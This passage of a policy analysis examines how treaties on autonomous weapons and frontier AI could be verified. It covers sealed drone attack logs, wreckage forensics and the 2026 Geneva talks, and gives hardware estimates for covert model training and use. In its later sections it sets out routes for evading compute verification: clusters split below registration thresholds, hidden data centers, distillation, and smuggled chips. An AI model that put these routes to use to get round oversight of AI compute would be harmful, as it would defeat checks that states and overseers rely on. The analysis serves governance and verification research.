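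*Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) adapts the idea to weapons that destroy themselves. The drone would send its data to the control station before the attack, and the station would compute and store both hashes. A glass box on every $500 drone could be a substantial expense, but one at the control station would survive the attack and could serve hundreds of flights.

Jamming is a bigger problem, since the scheme depends on the radio link that onboard AI is meant to replace. Fiber-optic drones would avoid this problem because they stay connected until impact. A drone with terminal guidance could send its record when the pilot locked onto the target, perhaps a kilometer away and outside the jammer's range. At 20 meters a second, it would then fly for 50 seconds without contact, and the record could not show whether the software had switched to something else.

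A hash also proves only that nobody has changed the record since the glass box sealed it, and the record may have been misleading from the start. A state could seat an operator at a screen to approve every target the software suggested, and the video would show a hand pressing a button. To address part of this problem, Gubrud and Altmann would require commanders to have enough information to judge a target without relying on a machine's assessment. The time stamps would also help, since inspectors could see if someone had approved 200 targets at half a second each.

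Attacks without any record are harder to deal with. Altmann suggests that the treaty organization request some records at random and others when it has grounds for suspicion. If 1 percent of the records were false and experts could always tell, checking 300 at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. But a state that cheated with unregistered drones would create no records to sample. The victim would have to report the attack and demand the record, and on a crowded front the attacker might produce the record of a different drone that struck nearby. Altmann acknowledges that cheating still needs systematic study.

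iPRAW's *Verifying LAWS Regulation* (2019), by the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, gives policymakers an overview of the challenges without recommending a particular system. Harack and colleagues refer to it for technical and operational difficulties in demonstrating human control, and for further concerns about sealed logs. They ask whether data that a military stores centrally would match what happened on the weapon, and whether other states would trust a prover that can delay showing its records.

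A long delay protects the prover. Altmann expects it to last months, though probably not much more than a year, by which time the details should no longer affect the fighting. But an enemy would still learn from the records how operators work, what their cameras can see and how they choose targets. Ideally, software would check the encrypted records and report only whether the attack was legal, but nobody knows how to program a judgment such as whether a strike was proportionate. Until someone does, human examiners will have to watch the video, and Harack and colleagues note that the examiners will inevitably learn things they do not need to know.

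Even so, this is probably the best option for a state that wants to show its compliance. Altmann notes that armed forces already routinely record their remote-controlled attacks. An honest state could start sealing those recordings with little extra effort and use them to answer false accusations. The scheme offers much less protection against a state that intends to cheat.

### What wreckage can prove

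Kallenborn argues that arms control for autonomous weapons should focus on how armies use them, because building one takes little more than basic programming and requires nothing as conspicuous as a uranium enrichment plant. Captured weapons provide evidence without the attacker's cooperation. Both sides in Ukraine have lost many drones, which investigators can examine for flight logs, stored images, software and a receiver for remote commands.

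A missing receiver is strong evidence that nobody was steering the drone, but a state could easily defeat this test by installing a radio and not using it. The software is much better evidence. Ukraine could read a list of target categories in the Molniya modules because they were unencrypted. If they had been encrypted, investigators would have had only the hardware to examine, and a Jetson computer and a camera without an antenna could not have shown whether the drone chose its own target.

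Encrypting a computer's storage is routine, and Ukraine already encrypts its guidance software for reasons unrelated to a treaty. Russia will presumably do the same after the publicity about the Molniya. Kallenborn expects advanced military drones to have self-destruct functions. The most informative wreckage may therefore come from early or careless designs.

The parties to an agreement could try to design it so that encrypted wreckage still provides evidence. Harack and colleagues describe an ideal mechanism that would let investigators recover a model's fingerprint from a damaged weapon without recovering the model itself. Investigators could compare the fingerprint with a list of approved ones, and if it wasn't on the list, that would be evidence of a violation. If the treaty required fingerprints, a weapon without one would also be suspicious.

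Another weakness of wreckage as evidence is that the people who collect it are usually at war with the people who made the weapon. A neutral laboratory could examine a module, but it would have to trust the collectors' account of where they found it and whether they had altered it. Other states would probably want several samples from different places, with each drone sealed soon after recovery.

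The more widely an army uses the weapon, the more wreckage it leaves. If one drone in 20 failed to explode and stayed readable, a secret trial of ten would probably leave no readable wreckage, while a campaign with 1,000 would leave about 50 readable drones. Missing the small trial may be acceptable. Mittelsteadt quotes the American arms negotiator Paul Nitze's standard that effective verification must detect any militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the cheater its benefit. A handful of tests would seldom be militarily significant.

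Investigators can also look at how drones behave. Kallenborn suggests that sensors might detect reactions too fast for a person, and that one operator could hardly coordinate hundreds of drones. Altmann would count the separate groups in a swarm and ask whether the attacker had enough operators to control them. These clues can help investigators decide which records to demand. They prove little alone, because terminal guidance also reacts faster than a person can, and hundreds of drones can fly together on routes that people planned in advance.

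The first well-known accusation came in a UN report of March 2021, which alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had hunted down retreating soldiers in Libya. According to Kallenborn, the head of Turkey's defense industry agency denied that anyone had used the drone that way, but acknowledged that Turkish systems could do it. When both sides accept that a weapon could carry out such an attack, only evidence about the attack itself can settle the dispute.

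### Where the UN talks stand

States have not yet agreed on a rule to verify. They have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 parties. Its parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

A review conference in Geneva, planned for November 16 to 20, 2026, was supposed to decide whether to start negotiating binding rules on autonomous weapons. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarizes Guardian reporting, describes a proposal from an Irish-led group of 50 states under which experts would have met for 25 days in 2027 and produced a draft protocol that year. Russia, the United States and Israel were among those that opposed a timetable. Halfway through the conference, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer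 Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

The UN talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons did not produce a binding treaty. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia held up the agenda on the first day and later refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. By the evening of November 20, negotiators were considering a non-binding deal, according to *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (The Straits Times, 2026). The conference ended shortly before 5 a.m. the next day, according to *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). States agreed only to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may have no legal force. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks will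 continue until 2028.

Stanciuc blames Russia for the failure, while Løvold's headline names both Russia and the United States. Before the conference, the United States held that each state should impose its own controls in line with international humanitarian law, which would leave each government to check its own compliance. The Pentagon has set up a working group on autonomous weapons.

Some rules would be much easier to verify than others. A ban on all armed drones would be the easiest to check, because inspectors can see bomb bays and gun mounts. But Altmann counts about 40 countries that own armed drones and will not give them up soon. He argued in April 2024 that states could still ban autonomous weapons in advance, since no army yet depended on them, but warned that this opportunity might close within a few years. Russia's trials in 2026 suggest that the opportunity is closing.

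A rule requiring human control would need a definition of it that inspectors can apply. Gubrud and Altmann criticized the US military's directive on autonomy because it makes everything depend on whether an operator "selects" the target but doesn't explain what selection involves. For an attack like the one in Zaporizhzhia, a sealed record of a person ordering the launch might show compliance under one definition of human control and a violation under another.

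Some weapons rules have worked without inspections. Gubrud and Altmann cite expanding bullets and blinding lasers, which states regularly refrain from using even though neither ban has compliance measures. But those weapons offered a limited military advantage, while drones that keep working under jamming could offer a large one. A state that suspected its enemy of using such drones would have a strong reason to use them too.

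A later paper by Gubrud and Altmann, *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, proposes combining sealed logs with national intelligence and routine inspections of the places where states develop, test and store nearly autonomous weapons. Large test programs are hard to hide, so this might reveal preparations that examining a single drone would not. The approach would still require a treaty, but Altmann suggests that states could begin sealing records before they have one, as a voluntary measure to build confidence. They would need an intermediary that both sides trusted to hold the hashes and to confirm, when asked, that a recording was authentic.

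## How much could a state gain from computing that inspectors do not see?

A state would gain little over its rivals just by putting AI in its drones, because the rivals can lawfully use similar chips and models. It could gain more by secretly using a frontier model to develop weapons software. That work might take only about 100 days on 75 H100s, which would fit in a shipping container. Training the model would probably take far more computing, so inspectors would have their best chance of catching the state during training. They would not have that chance if the state had stolen the model or kept it from before the agreement.

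No published source gives hardware totals for the three cases below, so the totals here are rough estimates that depend on the assumptions stated with each.

### Four claims behind the worry

The worry that small chips offer a way around an AI agreement combines four claims:

1. AI on small chips gives an army a real advantage.
2. A covert model would increase that advantage.
3. Inspectors would not see the weapons using the results.
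4. Checking data centers would therefore not stop a state from cheating.

A state could use distillation to transfer capabilities from a covert model to smaller models that run on weapons. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that distillation separates what a deployed model can do from the original training run.

Ukraine's experience suggests that AI on small chips helps in combat, although the best figures come from interviews. Inspectors would almost certainly not see this AI, because nobody can yet check what software a drone will run in battle.

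It is less clear that a covert model would add much. By CSIS's figures, drones with onboard guidance already succeed 70 to 80 percent of the time, so flawless guidance would produce at most 25 to 43 percent more hits per drone. A covert model would have to improve something other than guidance to make a large difference.

Checking data centers can still be useful, because a state must train a covert model, steal it or hold it back when the agreement begins. Harack and colleagues argue that strict control of one stage of AI development can make later stages easier to govern, for example by making it infeasible to create models above a certain size. They also warn that rules on these early stages are too blunt to solve every problem.

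### Small models that break no rule

Suppose a state puts a guidance computer in each of a million attack drones and trains the vision model on its own footage. One Ukrainian maker gave a price of $50 to $100 per computer, so a million would cost $50 million to $100 million. Training the model takes a day or two on one gaming graphics card. An agreement on frontier AI allows all of this, so inspectors have no violation to find.

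The military effect could still be large. If 15 percent of drones hit their targets without AI guidance and 75 percent do with it, a million drones would score 600,000 more hits. But the state gets this benefit from using AI, not from cheating, and its rivals can get it too. To gain a lead, it would have to adopt AI guidance sooner or build more drones than they do.

Drones that choose their own targets could also let an army attack faster. An army with 5,000 pilots, each flying ten drones a day, needs 20 days to use up a million drones. If the drones needed no pilots, the army could launch them as fast as its ground crews could prepare them. This might make a surprise attack more tempting. All of the proposed limits on training would allow the small models these drones use, so only an agreement about weapons would address this risk.

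### A covert model that develops weapons software

In the second case, the state secretly trains a frontier model and uses it to write software, label images and train smaller models. The army then installs the software and smaller models on its drones.

The table shows the hardware needed to train the model in 100 days, assuming that H100s run at half their peak 8-bit speed, as in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, and that each costs $30,000 and draws 1 kilowatt including cooling.

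| Size of training run (operations) | H100s needed | Power | Cost of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 120 | 0.12 MW | $3.6 million |
| 10²⁵ | 1,200 | 1.2 MW | $36 million |
| 10²⁶ | 12,000 | 12 MW | $360 million |
| 10²⁷ | 120,000 | 120 MW | $3.6 billion |

The terms of the agreement would determine which of these runs are violations. Koopmanschap and Barten found four proposals that would ban training above a fixed number of operations. One sets the limit at 10²⁴, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷.

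Satellites could probably find the sites for the two largest runs if the state did not disguise them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software that searches satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. A state could also use fewer chips for longer. A run of 10²⁶ operations spread over 300 days would need about 4,000 H100s, too few for satellites to find reliably.

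A state might instead hide a large site. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that building an underwater facility with 100,000 H100-equivalents is technically feasible, but so slow and expensive that it makes sense only if concealment is the main goal. Intelligence services might also notice the construction or later maintenance. According to the study, a cheater would have much easier options, such as a data center in a mine, which is simpler to maintain and whose construction can be disguised as ordinary mining.

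The state could also split the work among small sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that the draft treaty did not deal adequately with this threat. The threat is difficult to address partly because developers now do much of their training by having models produce text and then learn from it. The Institute for Progress's *The H20 Problem* notes that this has made inference chips critical to developing frontier models. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* describes a 32-billion-parameter model trained over a global network open to anyone, with about four times as much computing for inference as for training. Chips doing the inference do not need fast links to one another, so a state could spread them across many buildings.

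Once the state has the model, it needs much less hardware to run it. The next table assumes that the model has a trillion parameters and uses 100 billion of them for each token, and that the H100s run it at a fifth of their peak speed.

| Job | Amount of work | Operations | H100s for 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write and test software | 1,000 AI agents, each processing 10 million tokens a day | 2 × 10²³ | 58 |
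| Label images | 100 million images at 1,500 tokens each | 3 × 10²² | 9 |
| Write training text for a small language model | 100 billion tokens | 2 × 10²² | 6 |
| Train the small model | 8 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 5 × 10²¹ | Less than 1 |
| Total | | 2.5 × 10²³ | About 75 |

Koopmanschap and Barten note that 100 H100s fit inside a 12-meter container without distinctive external cooling. With ten times as many agents, the work would take about 600 H100s, which is still too few for satellites to find reliably.

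The state might not need to keep its chips together in one container. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB of memory, enough for a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits per parameter. Five groups of 16, in five buildings with no connection between them, could do all the work in the table. The draft treaty requires registration only for groups of more than 16, so each group would be lawful until someone loaded the covert model onto it.

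The army can then copy the small model to its drones. If a million Orin Nanos ran it at once, each producing 19 tokens a second, they would match the output of about 770 H100s. The state would not need those H100s, because it would already have bought the computing as part of the drones.

A data-center regime would therefore have to catch this state while it was training the covert model or acquiring the chips. If the state had stolen the model or kept a copy of one it trained before the agreement, there might be no large training run to detect.

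Changes in how developers build AI could make detection even harder. Ansari describes how a model can compensate for less training by attempting a problem many times or reasoning for longer. An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations of training in one design might take only 10²⁴ in another. The training site would then need 120 H100s instead of 12,000. Even if the later development work took ten times as much computing, the two sites together would draw less than 1 megawatt. These figures are illustrative and do not come from an experiment. Compensating for less training in this way would also be much less useful on a drone, which has little time to reason.

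The state's gain is the difference between what it can do with the covert model and what it could have done with lawful models. For recognizing vehicles, the difference may be small, since existing models can already label most images. It may be larger for difficult engineering, such as coordinating hundreds of drones or working out how to defeat a new jammer. No public evidence shows how large the difference is in either case.

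The largest gains might come from military science rather than drones. A paper on international security from OpenAI describes a hypothetical scenario in which, by 2030, AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. Ten years of research would then bring a century's worth of advances, and nuclear submarines might become much easier to find. Research of that kind would depend on hidden data-center chips, so a ban on AI in drones would not stop it.

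### A covert model that runs during operations

Some tasks are too hard for a small model, so the state may want the covert model itself to work during a war. That takes data-center accelerators for as long as the operation lasts. With the same model and chip speeds as before:

| Live use | Assumption | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 officers share the model | 50 tokens a second each | About 25 |
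| 1,000 command posts have their own copies | 8 H100s per copy, at 4 bits per parameter | 8,000 |
| 1,000 drones send it images | One image a second, 1,500 tokens each | About 760 |
| 10,000 drones send it images | Same | About 7,600 |

Sharing saves so many chips because one copy can answer many users at once. An army might still run separate copies, since a command post with its own server can keep working when its network fails. Sending drone images to the model takes a lot of computing, about three-quarters of an H100 for each drone, and requires radio links that drones with onboard AI can do without. A covert frontier model is therefore more likely to advise commanders than to steer drones.

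The 8,000 H100s needed to run the thousand separate copies would cost about $240 million and draw about 8 megawatts. If they were all in one building, they would form a data center close to the size that satellites can reliably detect. If they were spread over a thousand command posts, each post would have only eight chips, which is below the draft treaty's registration threshold. Inspectors would then depend on sales records, which might show that the chips were missing.

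A state that used fewer chips might lose part of the advantage it cheated to gain. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) finds that a model's measured performance depends partly on how much computing it gets for each task. Differences between frontier models are often clearer when the models get a lot of computing. If an officer's question needed ten times as much reasoning, the state would need ten times as many chips to answer it in the same time.

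American intelligence agencies appear to want far more hardware than any of these estimates. OECD's *US Approves $9 Billion for AI Chips Amid National Security Concerns* (2026), an automated summary of news coverage, reports that the government secretly approved $9 billion because agencies such as the NSA and CIA were short of chips. That would buy at most 300,000 H100s at $30,000 each, and fewer in practice because some of the money is for infrastructure. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that a state running large models throughout its intelligence services would have trouble hiding all the hardware.

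### How many chips could a state hide?

Estimates of how many chips inspectors might miss are much larger than most of these needs. Koopmanschap and Barten put the world's unaccounted-for chips at around a million, though many may have innocent owners. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, most likely about 660,000, or roughly a third of the country's AI computing. China could declare these chips to inspectors if it joined an agreement, but the estimate shows how many chips can move without appearing in official sales records.

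Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, gives a more optimistic estimate. Rodriguez and Cox describe it as an attempt to replace the AI race with about a decade of slower, more open development. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the project expects inspectors to trace 98.5 percent of existing chips through data centers and customer records. In a stock of 15 million H100-equivalents, the untraced 1.5 percent would be 225,000.

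| What the state does | Hidden H100s | Share of 225,000 | When a data-center regime could catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fields small lawful models | 0 | 0% | Never, because it breaks no rule |
| Trains a covert model with 10²⁶ operations | 12,000 | 5% | When it acquires the chips or during training |
| Uses the model to develop weapons software | 75 | 0.03% | Probably not at this stage |
| Installs the software on a million drones | 0 | 0% | Not at this stage |
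| Runs 1,000 live copies | 8,000 | 4% | When it acquires the chips, or in use if they are in one place |

No single state would hold all the missing chips, but a state would need only a small share of them to run a serious covert project. Even a search that found 98.5 percent of the world's chips could therefore miss such a project. The project would still be small next to a declared program with hundreds of thousands of chips. That difference in size matters if military advantage depends on having the best model, but less so if a covert model only has to be good enough to improve weapons.

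### What else limits the gain

Software makes each weapon more useful, but the state still has to build the weapons. A million drones carrying 3.5 kilograms of explosives each, as much as Russia's V2U can carry, need 3,500 tonnes of explosives, enough to fill roughly half a million 155-millimeter artillery shells. Airframes and motors have to come from factories that an enemy can see and bomb. Batteries limit the number of drones less, since a million 80-watt-hour packs store about as much energy as the batteries of a thousand electric cars. But they also limit how far each drone can fly, and a better AI model cannot extend that range much.

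Armies also take time to adopt new technology. Carnegie Endowment (2026) writes that whether the United States keeps its military edge may depend on how fast it builds, adopts and fields such technology. The obstacles it discusses include industrial capacity, testing, integration with existing systems and oversight. A state willing to cheat might skip some of the oversight, but it would have more trouble skipping the tests, because software that fails in fog or attacks its own side's trucks would leave its army worse off than having no such software.

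Secrecy makes testing harder. Engineers can run simulations in a hidden data center, but they learn most from flying real drones against jammers, decoys and moving vehicles. Large trials are hard to conceal, and the enemy's newest decoys may not appear until the war begins. The state also has to limit how many people know about the covert model, which slows fitting its products into the army.

Any lead could be short-lived once fighting starts, because the enemy would adapt its defenses and could copy the distilled model from captured drones that stored it unencrypted. But a covert model might help its owner adapt faster, which could be worth more than the first version of the software.

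Rivals have the same kinds of chips, so they can respond with small models of their own that the agreement allows. A state that cheated could gain a large advantage over an opponent with none of this technology, but that opponent would be nearly as vulnerable to a state that kept the agreement.

### How quickly an update could spread

These limits apply mainly to building new weapons. If a state already has a million drones with capable computers, it can improve them all without building anything. A 4 GB language model takes about half a minute to copy over an Orin Nano's network connection. A depot updating ten drones at a time could finish a thousand in under an hour, and the other depots could do the same that night.

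Suppose the update, which satellites could not detect, raised the drones' success rate from 75 to 90 percent. A million drones would then score 150,000 more hits. To get as many extra hits with the old software, the state would need 200,000 more drones, which would take more than five weeks to build at Ukraine's 2024 rate of nearly 2 million a year.

An update that changed what the drones could do would matter more. It could let a stockpile of drones bought for terminal guidance find their own targets, so the army could use them without thousands of new pilots. Rivals who had counted the pilots would underestimate how quickly the army could attack. This is the best argument for taking hidden computing seriously, although a small model trained lawfully might be enough to make the drones autonomous in this way.

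Updating everything at once is also risky for the state. A software mistake would affect every drone, and an enemy who found a camouflage pattern that fooled one drone could use it against all of them. A careful army would test the update on a few units first, but it would lose some of the speed and surprise.

### What states could do about the gap

| Response | What it would help with | Main cost |
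|---|---|---|
| Exclude embedded AI openly and rely on deterrence | Avoids rules that nobody can check | Leaves battlefield AI unrestricted |
| Guard training and model weights more strictly | Covert training, theft and distillation at declared sites | Intrusive monitoring, and years of development first |
| Account for advanced chips at the factory | Hidden training and large-scale live use | Needs chip makers' cooperation and misses existing chips |
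| Lower the thresholds | Smaller groups of declared chips | Many more sites to inspect, with hidden ones still hard to find |
| Limit numbers of weapons | The damage any software could do | Armies resist it, and small drones are hard to count |

Excluding embedded AI is the least demanding option. Proposals like the one by Baker and colleagues already leave out small hardware. If states make this exclusion explicit, nobody will mistake a drone with a new chip for a violation. States would have to deter each other from using such weapons by being able to respond, as they do with most conventional arms.

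Harack and colleagues describe an arrangement that might work for two states that believe developing AI shifts power between them much more than running it does. The states could keep development in large data centers at known locations and let each other run finished models in mobile containers at secret locations. A state that began to break out of the agreement would expose its development sites to attack but keep much of the computing it needed to fight, so both states would have less reason to strike first. The arrangement depends on their belief that development matters much more, but the estimate of 75 H100s suggests that running a model can also be a powerful form of development.

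Stricter protection of model weights would help against theft from declared data centers, but text generated there could also be used to train models elsewhere. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes giving a group of, for example, 128 chips fast connections to one another and a very slow connection to the outside. The outside link would be fast enough to carry text to users but too slow for the group to join a larger training run. At the speeds assumed above, 128 H100s could generate 100 billion tokens of text in under five days. That is enough to train the small language model in the development case, so a link slow enough to prevent distributed training would still allow distillation.

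*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes a possible remedy in which devices on every data cable would hash everything that enters or leaves the data center. An auditor could later demand the original data and have a privacy-preserving facility check it. The operator could not then easily smuggle out a distilled model, or the text to train one, by passing it off as the output of permitted work. The scheme would not help with a data center that inspectors did not know about.

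Tracking chips from the factory is the most promising way to keep new ones out of secret data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only three companies make high-bandwidth memory, and that TSMC dominates the packaging that joins it to the processor. In their view, if inspectors track every new chip, they need to search for hidden chips only when the agreement begins. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also favors tracking chips over searching for secret data centers.

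A hidden stock of chips would also shrink over time and fall behind newer hardware unless the state kept replacing it. *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, a commentary on the website If Anyone Builds It about the draft treaty's factory rules, says that AI chips typically last only a few years. Factories can keep producing chips for much longer, so the commentary recommends stricter rules for manufacturing equipment than for the chips themselves. But replacing 75 H100s would not be difficult, since they are fewer than four in every million of the world's frontier chips. Factory accounting based on high-bandwidth memory would also miss drone modules such as the Jetson, which lack it.

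Lower thresholds look less useful. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 data centers worldwide draw more than 0.1 megawatts, about as much as 100 H100s. Millions of ordinary commercial buildings draw similar amounts. Harack and colleagues say that including consumer graphics cards would bring in a "staggering number of chips". A lower threshold would make honest owners register more equipment, but a cheater could still keep 75 H100s in a warehouse. A lower threshold makes more sense for chips that inspectors can already track from the factory.

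Limits on weapons would restrain states no matter how good their software became. If a state could have only 10,000 long-range missiles and 75 percent already reached their targets, perfect guidance could add at most 2,500 hits. Inspectors have experience with this kind of counting. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* reports that the Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles had identical first stages, though the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors could use physical measurements to verify that treaty, but such measurements cannot show what an AI model will do.

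Small drones are much harder to count, because many workshops can assemble them from civilian parts, so limits would better suit missiles, their launchers and large drones such as the Shahed. Harack and colleagues note that rival states have accepted important limits on nuclear weapons but not on most conventional arms. States that are at war, or fear one, would have little reason to start by limiting the cheap drones they depend on most.
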